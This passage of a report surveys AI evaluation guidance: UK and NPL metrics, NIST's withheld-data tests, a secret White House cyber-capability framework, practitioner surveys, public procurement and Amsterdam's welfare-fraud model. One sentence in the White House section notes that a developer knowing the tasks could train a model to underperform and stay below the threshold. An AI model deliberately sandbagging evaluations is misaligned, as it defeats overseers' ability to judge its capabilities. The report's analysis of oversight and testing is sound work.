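These lessons come from volunteers, some of whom sell testing, and the pilot had no comparison group. They are still plausible, partly because several are inconvenient for the testing firms, which would find it easier to sell the same test to everyone. The pilot produced no common score for the 17 applications. The Authority moved a little closer to one in 2025 with a draft "starter kit" of tests for four risks that many applications share: false statements, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability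 to hostile prompts.

### The UK's cross-government framework

*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025) is a framework for British government departments that build or buy AI. It sets out 21 quality attributes, including fairness, security and accessibility. Boban works at the Government Digital Service and chairs the government's community of software testers, and several of the reviewers test software for other departments. The framework reflects this background and offers much more on test technique than the process guidance does.

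One table shows at which of seven life-cycle stages, from planning to monitoring, a team should consider each attribute. A second table shows which of nine test modules cover each attribute. Fairness, for example, appears at three stages and in two modules, so a team starting with fairness can go straight to those.

The modules differ by type of AI. For a system of fixed rules, Boban gives the example of a benefit that requires an income below £20,000 and savings below £5,000. The tester tries someone who meets both conditions, someone who fails one, someone who fails both, and someone who earns exactly £20,000. If the programmer wrote "at most" instead of "below", only the last case would reveal the error. For machine-learning models, Boban suggests metamorphic testing, which works even when nobody knows the correct answer. The tester changes an input in a way that should not affect the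 output and checks that the output stays the same. For the chatbot, a tester could reword a question or change the claimant's name.

Some of the metrics measure human control, which process guidance tends to treat as a yes-or-no question. Before launch, a team should be able to measure the "mean time to shutdown", the average time from when someone starts switching the system off until it is fully disabled. An office that measured it would have discovered the password problem described earlier. Another metric, the override rate, is the percentage of the system's decisions that staff reverse. Boban notes that a high rate may indicate a poor model or a lack of trust in it. A low rate may mean that the model is good or that staff have stopped checking its decisions.

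How much testing a system needs depends on its risk. Before testing, the team classifies the system by factors such as its effect on legal rights and safety, the scale of its use and the novelty of the technology. Boban contrasts an assistant that corrects typing errors with an AI that diagnoses illness. The riskiest systems need exhaustive testing, and perhaps an external audit or formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that software meets its specification. Low-risk tools can have lighter checks, but the checks must still cover every relevant attribute.

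The benefits chatbot falls between these two examples, and the framework has no scale for converting a level of risk into a number of test cases. One department might write 50 questions and another 2,000, and both could call their testing proportionate. Boban wants the framework to set a minimum baseline for systems that affect the public but also to remain a tool that departments can tailor, "not a checklist or a rigid standard", and these two aims are in tension.

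The framework's many numbers illustrate how to write up a result, but readers could easily mistake them for pass marks. In a sample scorecard, a system passes on fairness because no disparity exceeds 3 per cent. In a sample annual audit, the figure is 2 per cent. The team sets the actual targets and should record them during planning. If a disparity between groups remains after testing, someone has to sign it off and give reasons.

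### Metrics from the National Physical Laboratory

The UK's measurement institute gives more guidance on formulas. Its paper *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on classifiers, models that assign each case to a category. It describes the metrics for basic performance as well established, but stresses that their interpretation depends on what the classifier is used for.

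For example, suppose an office runs a fraud detector on 1,000 claims, of which 50 are fraudulent. The detector flags 60 claims, and 30 of those are fraudulent.

| Metric | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct decisions out of all decisions | 950 of 1,000, or 95% |
| Precision | Fraudulent claims among those flagged | 30 of 60, or 50% |
| Recall | Flagged claims among the fraudulent ones | 30 of 50, or 60% |
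| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | About 0.55 |

The program's accuracy is no better than that of a program that never flagged anything, which would also be right 950 times out of 1,000. The precision means that half the people the office investigates will be innocent, and the recall means that two frauds in five will go undetected. A guideline that required "95 per cent accuracy" would pass the program that flags nothing, so a pass mark means little until someone has chosen the right metric.

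Many classifiers also report how confident they are in each prediction. To check these confidence scores, Adel and colleagues recommend calibration analysis, in which the tester groups predictions with similar probabilities and compares them with what happened. If the detector rated 200 claims as 80 per cent likely to be fraudulent, about 160 of them should be fraudulent. If only 100 are, caseworkers who rely on the percentages will greatly overestimate the chance of fraud. The comparison requires labelled cases that the developer did not use for training.

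They describe two metrics for bias. Demographic parity requires a model to give favourable outcomes to each group at the same rate. Disparate impact compares how heavily negative effects fall on different groups. A tool that approves 60 per cent of men's claims and 48 per cent of women's fails demographic parity by 12 percentage points. Neither metric accounts for whether the claims were valid, so an unequal rate justifies investigation but does not prove unfairness. Deleting gender or race from the data may not prevent bias, because a model can often infer them from other attributes, such as a person's neighbourhood.

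To test adaptability, the tester can run a model on data from a different source and see how much its performance drops. Adel and colleagues are much less confident about measuring explainability. One clinician may find an explanation of a diagnosis sound while another finds the same explanation unacceptable. Levene and colleagues do discuss metrics for explainability and privacy, which suggests that getting people to agree on what a number means is harder than inventing one.

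Neither report includes general pass marks. The formulas apply to the chatbot only after someone has marked each answer right or wrong, and the result can be no more reliable than that marking.

### NIST's tests on withheld data

NIST also runs tests itself, and in July 2026 it added the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) to its existing evaluations. In AITE, outside organisations supply datasets that nobody else can access, developers submit models, and NIST computes the scores. The datasets are kept private mainly because public test questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well because it has seen the answers (NIST, 2026).

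The programme started with three tasks, all combining images and text. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives a metric and a number of trials for each. In the first, a model uses measurements from quantum dots, tiny semiconductor devices, to estimate which state a device is in (641 trials). In the second, it judges whether software has correctly identified a set of genetic variants (10,000 trials). In the third, it decides whether three video frames show a public safety event (3,000 trials).

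NIST's *AITE Test Results* lists scores for a single example model, released in autumn 2025, each with a 95 per cent confidence interval. On the genetic task, the model's average error rate was 0.56, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.57. This metric averages the rates of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting. A program that always answered "correct" would score 0.5, because one rate would be 1 and the other 0. The example model therefore did worse than a program that ignores the image. NIST publishes no pass mark, but this simple baseline is enough to rule the model out for the task.

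The video task uses a weighted metric, so missed events and false alarms can count differently. Even a neutral tester has to judge which mistakes matter when setting the weights, and a city with few emergency crews might reasonably prefer different ones.

Unlike most test guidance, AITE provides independent results, because NIST rather than the vendor computes the score and publishes it next to the model's name. However, outsiders cannot inspect the questions to see whether they resemble real use. NIST's *FAQs* warn readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, and a result is not an endorsement. NIST hopes to expand to hundreds of tests. A benefits agency could in principle offer a set of real questions, but in the early phases NIST will accept only a few datasets, chosen partly for ease of integration. Even if NIST accepted the questions, a score would describe the submitted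 model, and not necessarily the office's whole system, including its rule database and clerk.

### The White House's unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a second US government testing scheme, which is voluntary for developers and covers the most capable models. Officials develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have reached it. Developers of those models can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

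A model that reaches this threshold is good enough at cyber tasks for the government to want an early look. Reaching it does not show that the model is trustworthy, because the model could still be very reliable or very unreliable in other ways. The benefits office would therefore learn almost nothing about the chatbot from a vendor's statement that its model had "been through the White House framework."

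The office also cannot look up the framework's details. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House announced the completed framework on 3 August without disclosing the document, the metrics or a start date. Only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). A lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy produced 132 pages of records in September, but Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that nearly all the substance was blacked out. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit.

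Some secrecy makes sense for these tests. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to do badly on them and so stay below the threshold, and publishing detailed hacking tests might help attackers. Critics object to how much is secret. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who rejected "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. For AITE, by contrast, NIST withholds the test data but publishes the task, the metric and the score. The White House could probably publish at least the procedure and the kinds of ability it measures without revealing the tasks, although the case for hiding the exact threshold is stronger.

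### Comparing the guidance

An office that needs a test now will have to assemble one. It could take the attributes and test techniques from the UK framework and the formulas from the National Physical Laboratory. It could also write down its threshold before testing, as Article 9 requires, and withhold its test questions from the vendor, as NIST does. It will have to work out and defend the threshold on its own.

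| Guidance | Characteristics covered | Metrics named | Thresholds given | Who checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 25059 and TS 25058 | Software quality in general, with additions for AI | Evaluator selects them | None | Whoever carries out the evaluation |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Any that the tester selects | Mainly test methods, not metrics | None | The tester |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | None; provider must declare its accuracy metrics | None; provider sets them before testing | Usually the provider; an outside body for some systems |
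| AI Verify | Eleven principles, three of them with technical tests | Yes, for fairness, explainability and robustness | None | The organisation itself, or a tester it hires |
| UK testing framework | 21 quality attributes | Yes, many as examples | Examples only | The department, sometimes with an external auditor |
| National Physical Laboratory reports | Mainly accuracy, uncertainty, adaptability, bias, privacy and explainability | Yes, mostly for classifiers | None | The developer or a third party |
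| NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | Performance on three narrow tasks | One main metric per task | None | NIST |
| White House framework | Cyber capabilities | Not public | Not public; marks capability, not trustworthiness | The director of the National Security Agency |

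## Where developers say the guidance falls short

An office that wants a suitable test for its chatbot has to assemble one itself, and professional AI developers describe much the same problem. In seven studies published between 2024 and 2026, researchers asked developers how they evaluate their systems and what gets in the way. The studies are good evidence of why developers don't use guidance, but most of the samples are too small to estimate reliably how many don't.

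### Who took part

Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in practice*, asked 34 people who work on AI products the same questions about transparency, fairness, security and privacy, 23 of them in a survey and 11 in interviews. Half said their team had found a problem with trustworthiness and had not fixed it. Twelve said their team had fixed the problem, and five said a third party had dealt with it. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, and the participants had worked in AI for only two years on average. More than half said that no more than 30 per cent of their AI projects had reached production, so some of the unfixed problems may have been in prototypes that nobody used.

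*Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025), published soon after the EU AI Act became law, reports on interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK about assessing AI systems. Thirteen said that companies were rushing to introduce AI without properly considering the risks. Six of the 15 worked in IT infrastructure or security, three in data analytics, and the rest in jobs such as marketing, product design and customer support. None was a machine-learning engineer, so the study is better evidence about who handles compliance than about how anyone measures robustness.

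*Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) covers only representational harms, which occur when a system demeans a social group, portrays it less favourably than others or fails to recognise that it exists. A benefits chatbot would do this if it answered claimants of one nationality as though they were probably cheating. In the summer of 2024, the researchers interviewed 12 people who test language-model products for such harms, eight of them at large companies. All 12 had decided against using at least one public test. This is weak evidence about the industry as a whole, because the researchers also sent cold emails to 73 people and got only one interview. They warn that their sample probably leans towards people who had run into trouble.

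*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) examines AI audits, meaning independent evaluations of systems in use. It draws on interviews with 35 people and a catalogue of 390 audit tools, ranging from software to checklists. Some participants worked at technology companies, but others were journalists, academics, campaigners or government staff who examine systems that someone else built. The participants' complaints about access to data apply mostly to outsiders, but their views on metrics and tools are more relevant to developers, who often use the same ones.

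Three later studies concern products built on language models, usually models that another company supplies. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews held in early 2025 with 19 people at organisations ranging from start-ups to some of the largest American companies. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) covers agents, which are systems that use a language model and other software to carry out a task in several steps. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and survey answers about 86 agents in use or on trial. *AlphaEval* (2026) includes a survey of 27 companies that sell AI products.

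### Six complaints and their causes

Most of what participants said fits into six complaints. Each could have one of three causes: missing guidance, poor guidance, or a weak incentive to follow adequate guidance.

| Complaint | Studies in which participants raised it | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Principles do not translate into metrics | 4 of 7 | Missing guidance |
| Public tests do not fit the product | 3 of 7 | Poor guidance |
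| Nobody has shown that the tools work | 2 of 7 | Poor guidance |
| Responsibility is unclear | 1 of 7 | Weak incentive |
| Testing and repairs cost too much time or money | 4 of 7 | Weak incentive |
| Results do not show what to repair | 2 of 7 | Missing guidance |

The counts are rough because the researchers asked different questions. Only McCormack and colleagues asked at length about how companies organise compliance, which may be why unclear responsibility has a count of one. The causes are a matter of judgement, because researchers asked few participants whether better guidance would have changed what they did.

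### Principles without metrics

Eleven of the 15 professionals who spoke to McCormack and colleagues said they lacked standards specific to trustworthy AI, and eight said they lacked tools for assessing it. Five were confused about what the AI Act would mean for them.

About half of the tools that Ojewale and colleagues catalogued help people set standards, and 75 of those are statements of principle or something similar. Only 8 per cent of the standards tools come with any code or data. One auditor at a civil society organisation said that it was unclear which metrics to use, even with a legal benchmark in mind. For example, if a rule required a benefits office's software to treat men and women fairly, the office would still have to decide how to measure fairness, because the software could approve both groups' claims equally often and still wrongly reject more eligible women than eligible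 men.

Even with a metric, developers may not know which scores should concern them. One participant told Harvey and colleagues that a test leaves you with a number, and then "when will this number become problematic?" The researchers suggest a fairly easy remedy, in which test makers publish the range of scores their test gives on well-known datasets and explain how to read them. A team that scored 0.3 could then at least see whether that was unusual.

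People may have called some guidance missing because they hadn't found it. In the study by Baldassarre and colleagues, participants rated a tool that would explain a model's outputs after training highest among tools for preventing problems, although established tools for this already existed. The researchers suggest that these tools may not have suited the participants' problems, or that participants didn't know about them. Participants also liked the idea of a reference book that matches known problems with solutions, which would help if they didn't know about the tools but not if the tools were unsuitable.

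The UK government's testing framework and the National Physical Laboratory's paper on classifiers have narrowed the gap since most of these interviews. But without pass marks, there is still no general answer to the participant's question about when a number becomes problematic.

### Public tests that do not fit the product

All 12 of Harvey and colleagues' participants had rejected public tests as not specific enough, and five said they could not use any of the public tests for representational harm. One participant needed tests based on situations that arise at work, but the available tests used casual conversation. Another doubted that a ready-made list of racial stereotypes would match those that might appear in a particular product. The benefits chatbot, for example, could do well on a public test that involves completing sentences about different nationalities and still ask claimants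 with foreign names for more proof of income than other claimants.

Participants also found faults in the tests. One participant examined a dataset meant to measure gender bias in software for detecting hate speech, and found that many of the samples merely contained words related to gender. Another said that every public benchmark the team used had a few rows that made no sense. Six of the 12 participants were uncomfortable using public benchmarks at all, because a model may have seen the questions during training.

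Pan and colleagues found that 75 per cent of teams that build AI agents do not use formal benchmarks, because few are available for their tasks and new ones are hard to create. These teams rely instead on expert feedback or A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of the product and the team compares the results.

A government auditor told Ojewale and colleagues about a related problem. Some tools test a model by altering its inputs, but the altered inputs may describe people who could not exist. If a tool changes a claimant's age from 70 to 20 and leaves the state pension in place, the model's answer shows little about how it treats young claimants.

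Developers need guidance on building their own tests or adapting existing ones. More public tests would not solve most of these problems, because a test general enough for everyone will rarely match one office's claimants. Harvey and colleagues recommend that test makers first write down exactly what they mean by a concept such as "stereotype", then build the test from parts that users can replace. An office could keep the definition and swap in questions about housing benefit. It would then have to check again that the test is valid, because a test that works for one product may not work for another.

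Even a suitable test can be unusable. One of Harvey and colleagues' participants could not send customers' data to an outside tool, and another had to recreate a dataset because of its licence. A third worked for an organisation that wanted a short list of cases the product must always pass, as in ordinary software testing, and could not see how to get "the 30 cases that should not fail" from a large benchmark. Such a list is useful for catching the return of known faults, but it is much weaker evidence of overall quality. Even if the 30 cases were a random sample of real questions, a product that passed them all could still fail on nearly 10 per cent of real questions.

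### Tools that nobody has checked

Developers who do find a tool can seldom tell whether it works. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 226 tools for responsible AI and found evidence that anyone had checked usability or effectiveness for only 82 (36 per cent).

The reviewers set a low standard for counting a tool as validated, accepting even a hypothetical case study. They list ALTAI, the EU expert group's checklist, as an example of a validated tool, although four assessments of the same shopping recommender with ALTAI produced very different scores. The share of tools with good evidence behind them is therefore probably well below 36 per cent. However, a tool can work even if nobody has published a validation of it, and the reviewers note that experts built some of the unvalidated tools in consultation with the people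 concerned.

Gunashekar, van Soest and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Examining the landscape of tools for trustworthy AI*, a study for the research institute RAND Europe. They identified 233 tools from the UK and US over eight weeks in the winter of 2023–24. They found little evidence of formal assessment of these tools, and no systematic comparison of those that do similar jobs. The reviews are not fully independent, because they cover some of the same tools, and Kuehnert and colleagues drew on the catalogue by Ojewale and colleagues.

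One of the few assessments that the RAND Europe team found was by the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body, which examined tools for auditing hiring software. It concluded that many were not robust enough to ensure that an employer complied with UK equality law. An employer could therefore have received a clean result while breaking the law. One reason was that the tools typically measured bias at a single moment, although its effects can build up over time.

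In the study by Ojewale and colleagues, an auditor at a start-up was not convinced that some of the methods were valid. Judging by GitHub activity, the most popular tool for analysing performance in that catalogue was SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. Critics argue that SHAP values are easy to misuse and may be unsuitable for judging whether a decision was just.

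In April 2025, the publicly funded research programme Responsible AI UK held a workshop on why organisations seldom use such tools. The resulting white paper, *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025), cites a lack of evidence about effectiveness, cost and benefit as one reason. It adds that the OECD had 939 tools in its online catalogue that July but did not assess whether they were effective. Most of the contributors were researchers or people who make toolkits, so they do not represent users well, but they had little to gain from admitting that evidence for toolkits is thin.

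The white paper describes one trial with users, in which delivery managers at the technology company Kainos used a set of cards with questions about responsible innovation and answered a survey every week for eight weeks. The managers generally liked the cards, which prompted teams to ask whether AI was the right tool for a job. The trial measured the managers' opinions but not whether their products had fewer faults. A more informative trial would give several teams the same chatbot with 20 deliberate faults, let half of the teams use the cards, and count how many faults each team found.

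### Unclear responsibility

Ten of McCormack and colleagues' 15 participants wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and ten described departments that communicate poorly with each other. Some departments regarded compliance paperwork as a distraction from their real work and thought another department should do it. Some participants were certain that the AI provider was accountable, while others found it hard to say who was when one company sells the data, another builds the model and a third puts it into a product.

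The AI Act makes the provider mainly responsible for a high-risk system, and under both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, organisations should assign roles. Many of the participants' employers apparently had not assigned them, or had not told their staff. Three participants mentioned new AI councils or steering committees. These bring departments together, but they can also make it easier for each member to assume that someone else is checking.

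The tools give organisations little help in dividing up the work. Kuehnert and colleagues found that 78 per cent of the validated tools address the work of developers, but only 18 per cent address that of an organisation's leaders and 11 per cent that of end users. About 60 per cent cover choosing and fitting a model, compared with 27 per cent for monitoring and 17 per cent for deciding whether AI is worth using in the first place. The reviewers conclude that it is often unclear who should use a tool and when. They had already excluded publications in which they could not identify any role or stage, so an ordinary search would probably turn up vaguer tools.

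In the *AlphaEval* survey, 19 of the 27 companies relied on developers to test as a side task. This fits the complaint about responsibility, although the survey did not establish why companies work this way. A start-up with five employees can hardly hire a tester, but a larger company that works this way leaves testing to people who also have a product deadline and may find it hard to report that the product isn't ready.

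### Cost, time and weak incentives

Twelve of the people Baldassarre and colleagues questioned gave reasons for leaving a problem unfixed. Seven said the solution would have taken too long, and six said it would probably have made the system perform worse, for example by reducing its accuracy. Five cited the human effort, five the lack of a tool to automate the work, and four the expense. Nobody said their team had no idea what to do. These teams mostly seem to have needed time and money more than instructions, although with only 12 answers, one or two more people could have changed the order of the reasons.

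Money can also influence the choice of model. A senior data analyst told McCormack and colleagues that staff offer company leaders several options for which data a model should use, with trade-offs between profit and bias. The analyst said the leaders choose mainly according to their financial targets. Better fairness metrics would show those leaders more precisely how much bias they were accepting, but might not change their choice.

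Some participants described incentives to pass an assessment regardless of the facts. They said that bonuses could depend on obtaining a certificate, and that auditors sometimes discussed problems with the company paying them before writing the official report. These allegations are serious, but the support for them is thin, since only two of the 15 participants raised financial pressure on auditors and the study's example is ISO 27001, an information security standard, not an AI one.

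Lack of time also affects which tests people choose and which harms they measure. One of Harvey and colleagues' participants said that their team usually made its own resources because it was hard to get time to look for existing ones. Others gave low priority to harms that they did not know how to reduce, but teams are unlikely to get money to fix a harm that nobody measures. Following NIST's rule that organisations should document what they do not measure would at least leave a record of these harms. Lack of funding made it particularly hard for the auditors in Ojewale and colleagues' study to get anyone to act on their findings.

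According to the white paper by RAi UK, small companies have the weakest case for spending money on assurance. They can't easily estimate what compliance is worth to them, they rarely see regulators punish similar companies, and they worry that a toolkit will soon be out of date. The last worry is reasonable, since the white paper describes a team that wrote a toolkit on transparency rules for small companies and then lacked the capacity to keep updating it. The EU's decision to postpone its rules for high-risk AI until December 2027 at the earliest has probably given companies another reason to wait.

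Better guidance can make testing cheaper, but it does not give companies a reason to pay for testing. A large buyer can give them one by requiring test results in its contracts.

### Results that do not show what to repair

van der Maden and colleagues describe teams that collect plenty of evaluation data and cannot turn it into improvements. They call this the results-actionability gap. A product built on a language model has several parts, including the written instructions to the model (the prompt), the search that retrieves documents, and the model itself. A score for the whole product doesn't reveal which part failed.

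This seems to conflict with Baldassarre and colleagues' finding that no team was at a loss for a solution. Differences between the products may explain this. Participants in the Baldassarre study most often fixed problems by improving the training data. The teams in the later study mostly used another company's model and could not retrain it. They could change the prompt or the search, but first had to work out which one was causing the problem.

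Suppose the benefits chatbot gets 50 test questions wrong. The office could give the model the correct rule by hand for each question and ask again. If 35 of the answers are now right, the search was probably the main problem, and the other 15 suggest a problem with the prompt or the model. The office would need to repeat each question a few times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. This test takes perhaps a day, but little of the published guidance tells developers to do it.

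Van der Maden and colleagues also defend "vibe checks", in which developers try the product and see whether the answers seem right. They consider these checks a necessary response to software whose outputs vary, though other researchers have treated them as a stopgap until better metrics are available. Van der Maden and colleagues are right that a person trying out a chatbot may notice a kind of failure that no one thought to test for. But an outsider cannot verify an impression, so a vibe check does little to demonstrate trustworthiness unless the developer writes down what they tried and adds the failures to the test set.

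### Whether the complaints apply to newer systems

Much of this evidence is older than the systems people now want to assess. Ojewale and colleagues finished collecting tools in September 2023, and Harvey and colleagues held their interviews in 2024. Their participants were mainly testing chatbots, search engines and filters for harmful content, whose output a person can read and judge.

The study by Pan and colleagues, which ran from April to November 2025, suggests that agents have made evaluation harder but that developers' complaints have changed little. Teams named reliability as their biggest challenge, and 74 per cent of the agents depended mainly on people to evaluate them. This was still practical because most of the agents were simple. Of the agents studied, 68 per cent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and checking ten steps may take a few minutes. An agent that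 takes a thousand steps would need a different method, such as checking a sample of steps or testing only the final result, and either could miss a harmful action along the way.

Developers also report problems with model updates. Some teams told Pan and colleagues that a newer model could break an agent that had worked well with the old one, so they kept both models running. In the *AlphaEval* survey, 17 of the 27 companies had low confidence that model updates improved their products. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria, which would make it hard for them to tell whether an update had helped.

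These newer samples have their own biases. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through events and professional networks, and they caution against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. They analysed only agents that had reached users or at least a trial, which excluded teams that gave up because they could not show that their agent worked, so the study may well understate how hard evaluation is.

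## Where public bodies say the guidance falls short

Public bodies have many of the same problems as developers. They also have some of their own, because they usually buy AI from someone else and have legal duties to everyone they use it on.

### What is different about a public body

The British trade association techUK (2026) points out in *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* that most organisations of every kind, not just government, get their AI through a contract. Government differs more in that people cannot switch to another provider. A shopper who dislikes one marketplace's recommendations can try another site, but a claimant has only one benefits office.

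That office also has to treat claimants equally and give reasons for its decisions, so a good average score is not enough. Suppose the benefits chatbot answers 95 per cent of all questions correctly, but only 80 per cent of those from people writing in a second language. A retailer might decide that the gap is too expensive to close, but the office might have to defend it in court.

In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached their equality duty in using facial recognition, because they had never satisfied themselves that the software was free of unacceptable bias. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, had brought the case. The manufacturer would not disclose details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The court did not find that the software was biased, but it held that the police could not delegate their duty. A public body in England and Wales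 must therefore still look for evidence about bias when a vendor refuses to share it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI in the public sector* suggests asking whether an AI system works, works for everyone, and works in context. A vendor's average score on its own data does not fully answer any of these questions.

### What city staff can find out from vendors

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most worked in IT or innovation departments and had some responsibility for buying or governing technology. Five of the seven cities could not build AI themselves.

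In a formal tender, a city publishes its requirements, scores the vendors' proposals and negotiates a contract, which gives staff several chances to ask for test results. But city employees also bought AI with a government purchasing card, accepted it for free, or joined a contract that another government had negotiated. Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI in these ways, although they base this on interviews and did not count purchases. Spending limits for purchasing cards are based on the assumption that cheap products carry little risk. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its vendor.

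Vendors also added AI features to software that cities already used, and staff sometimes could not switch them off. Guidance that consists of questions to ask in a tender does not help in these cases, because there is no tender.

When cities did hold a tender, they often judged AI by their criteria for ordinary software, such as security, ease of use and compatibility with other systems. Cities that rely on these criteria assume that the product does what it is supposed to do. One participant's team had recently bought a chatbot service without discussing with the vendor whether it might give people wrong information. Cities also had to sign a contract before they could use a paywalled product, and three participants regretted terms they had agreed to before problems appeared.

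Even when asked better questions, vendors often refused to complete a factsheet or describe their training data, saying the information was their intellectual property. Three participants described vendors who would not break down accuracy by demographic group. Without those figures or a test of its own, a city cannot tell whether a product works equally well for everyone.

Some staff got answers from vendors but could not interpret them. A privacy manager described asking for R-squared, the share of the variation in outcomes that a model's predictions account for, and asked, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" Developers also struggle to decide when a score should worry them. The existing purchasing guides deliberately leave thresholds to each city because cities differ in how much risk they will accept. Vendors also test on their own private datasets, so staff cannot just pick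 the product with the highest score.

Vendors often provided no evaluations after a product was bought. One city wanted to know whether its gunshot detection software was still effective, but the vendor offered neither results nor advice on testing, so the staff had to invent their own metrics. Four participants had evaluated products themselves, while seven thought this should be the vendor's job. Johnson and colleagues think government employees are better placed to do most of the evaluation, because they can represent residents and vendors are reluctant to report bad results. Their argument is persuasive for choosing what to measure but less so for doing the measuring, at least in a small city where no employee has the skills.

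Reviewers' power to block purchases also mattered, and it might differ between cities that use the same questionnaire. In one city where every AI purchase needed approval from a review, an IT director rejected a product after the vendor said that basic performance figures were "proprietary". In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead although the vendor had not met the city's standards.

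The study covers only seven cities, which the researchers found through professional contacts, and it leans towards large ones. They did not interview vendors, who might have described some of the refusals differently. The problems are probably worse in smaller places, because employees there more often felt unprepared and knew less about the help available.

### What auditors have found

National audits suggest that central governments are short of skills too. In *Use of AI in Government* (March 2025), the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that about half the roles advertised in the civil service's digital and data campaigns had gone unfilled the previous year. It also found that departments had published only 33 records in the government's register of algorithmic tools by January 2025. An outsider trying to check how a department had tested a tool would usually have found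 no entry for it.

In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined generative AI at selected agencies in July 2025. Officials told the GAO that they struggled to comply with federal policies and find enough technical resources and money. In September, the GAO counted 94 AI requirements that applied across the government or had government-wide implications. The count indicates how much an official may have to read, but not how many requirements conflict or how many apply to a particular system.

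These audits are independent of the departments they describe, so they are valuable evidence about staffing and compliance, but they do not test AI systems.

### What US federal agencies have to test

The main rules for federal agencies are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025). The rules are strictest for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. They must also offer human review and appeals where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were doing this, and they must stop using any high-impact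 system that does not comply.

M-25-21 requires agencies to test an AI system even when the vendor withholds its code, model or data. The agency can, for example, send the system questions and record its answers, or give the vendor test data and ask for the results. The first method gives better evidence because the vendor does not run the test. Like the process guidance, the memorandum specifies no metrics, sample sizes or pass marks.

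A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing. It directs agencies to ensure that contracts for high-impact AI contain the terms needed for these practices, including the ability to monitor performance after the purchase.

The government does not appear to have withdrawn either memorandum. M-25-21 replaced a similar one from the Biden administration, and *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) describes minimum risk-management practices under both presidents. Agencies were still using M-25-21's categories in August 2026, when the federal personnel office advised that software that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the group that needs extra risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

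Much in that advice depends on the meaning of "principal basis". If a recruiter almost always follows the software's assessment, the effect on applicants is much the same as if the software decided. An agency could check how often this happens with the override rate from the UK testing framework. The benefits chatbot would also be borderline, since it decides nothing but may persuade people not to claim.

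Agencies can also waive the practices. Under M-25-21, an agency's chief AI officer must justify a waiver in writing, report it within 30 days, review it every year and publish a summary. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's latest directive lets its chief AI officer waive any of the department's own AI requirements, including bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the directive doesn't provide for independent review, public notice or an expiry date. Because the directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, the conditions in M-25-21 should still apply to waivers of that memorandum's practices, but they may not apply to waivers of rules that exist only in the directive.

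Small, short pilots are also exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them and the agency applies the practices where it can. The exemption has some justification, because an agency can hardly learn how a system behaves in use without trying it. But a pilot can affect real people, and it may be the only time anyone finds out that earlier tests were misleading, as happened in Amsterdam.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

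Unlike most of the American cities, Amsterdam was developing its own model, so it had the code and training data, and it had people who could test them. According to the Pulitzer Center's page on the case, officials followed emerging best practices and invested a vast amount of time and money. Most of the details come from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom that obtained the code from the city.

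Staff in Amsterdam screened welfare applications for possible mistakes and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. A model called Smart Check was supposed to take over the screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of them, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and have the model do better than its caseworkers.

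It chose an Explainable Boosting Machine, a type of model that lets people see how each input affects the score. Smart Check used 15 inputs, none of which stated an applicant's gender or ethnic background, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The developers knew leaving out these characteristics might not prevent bias, so they also compared the model's errors across groups. The results depend heavily on the measure used, as these figures for the original model show.

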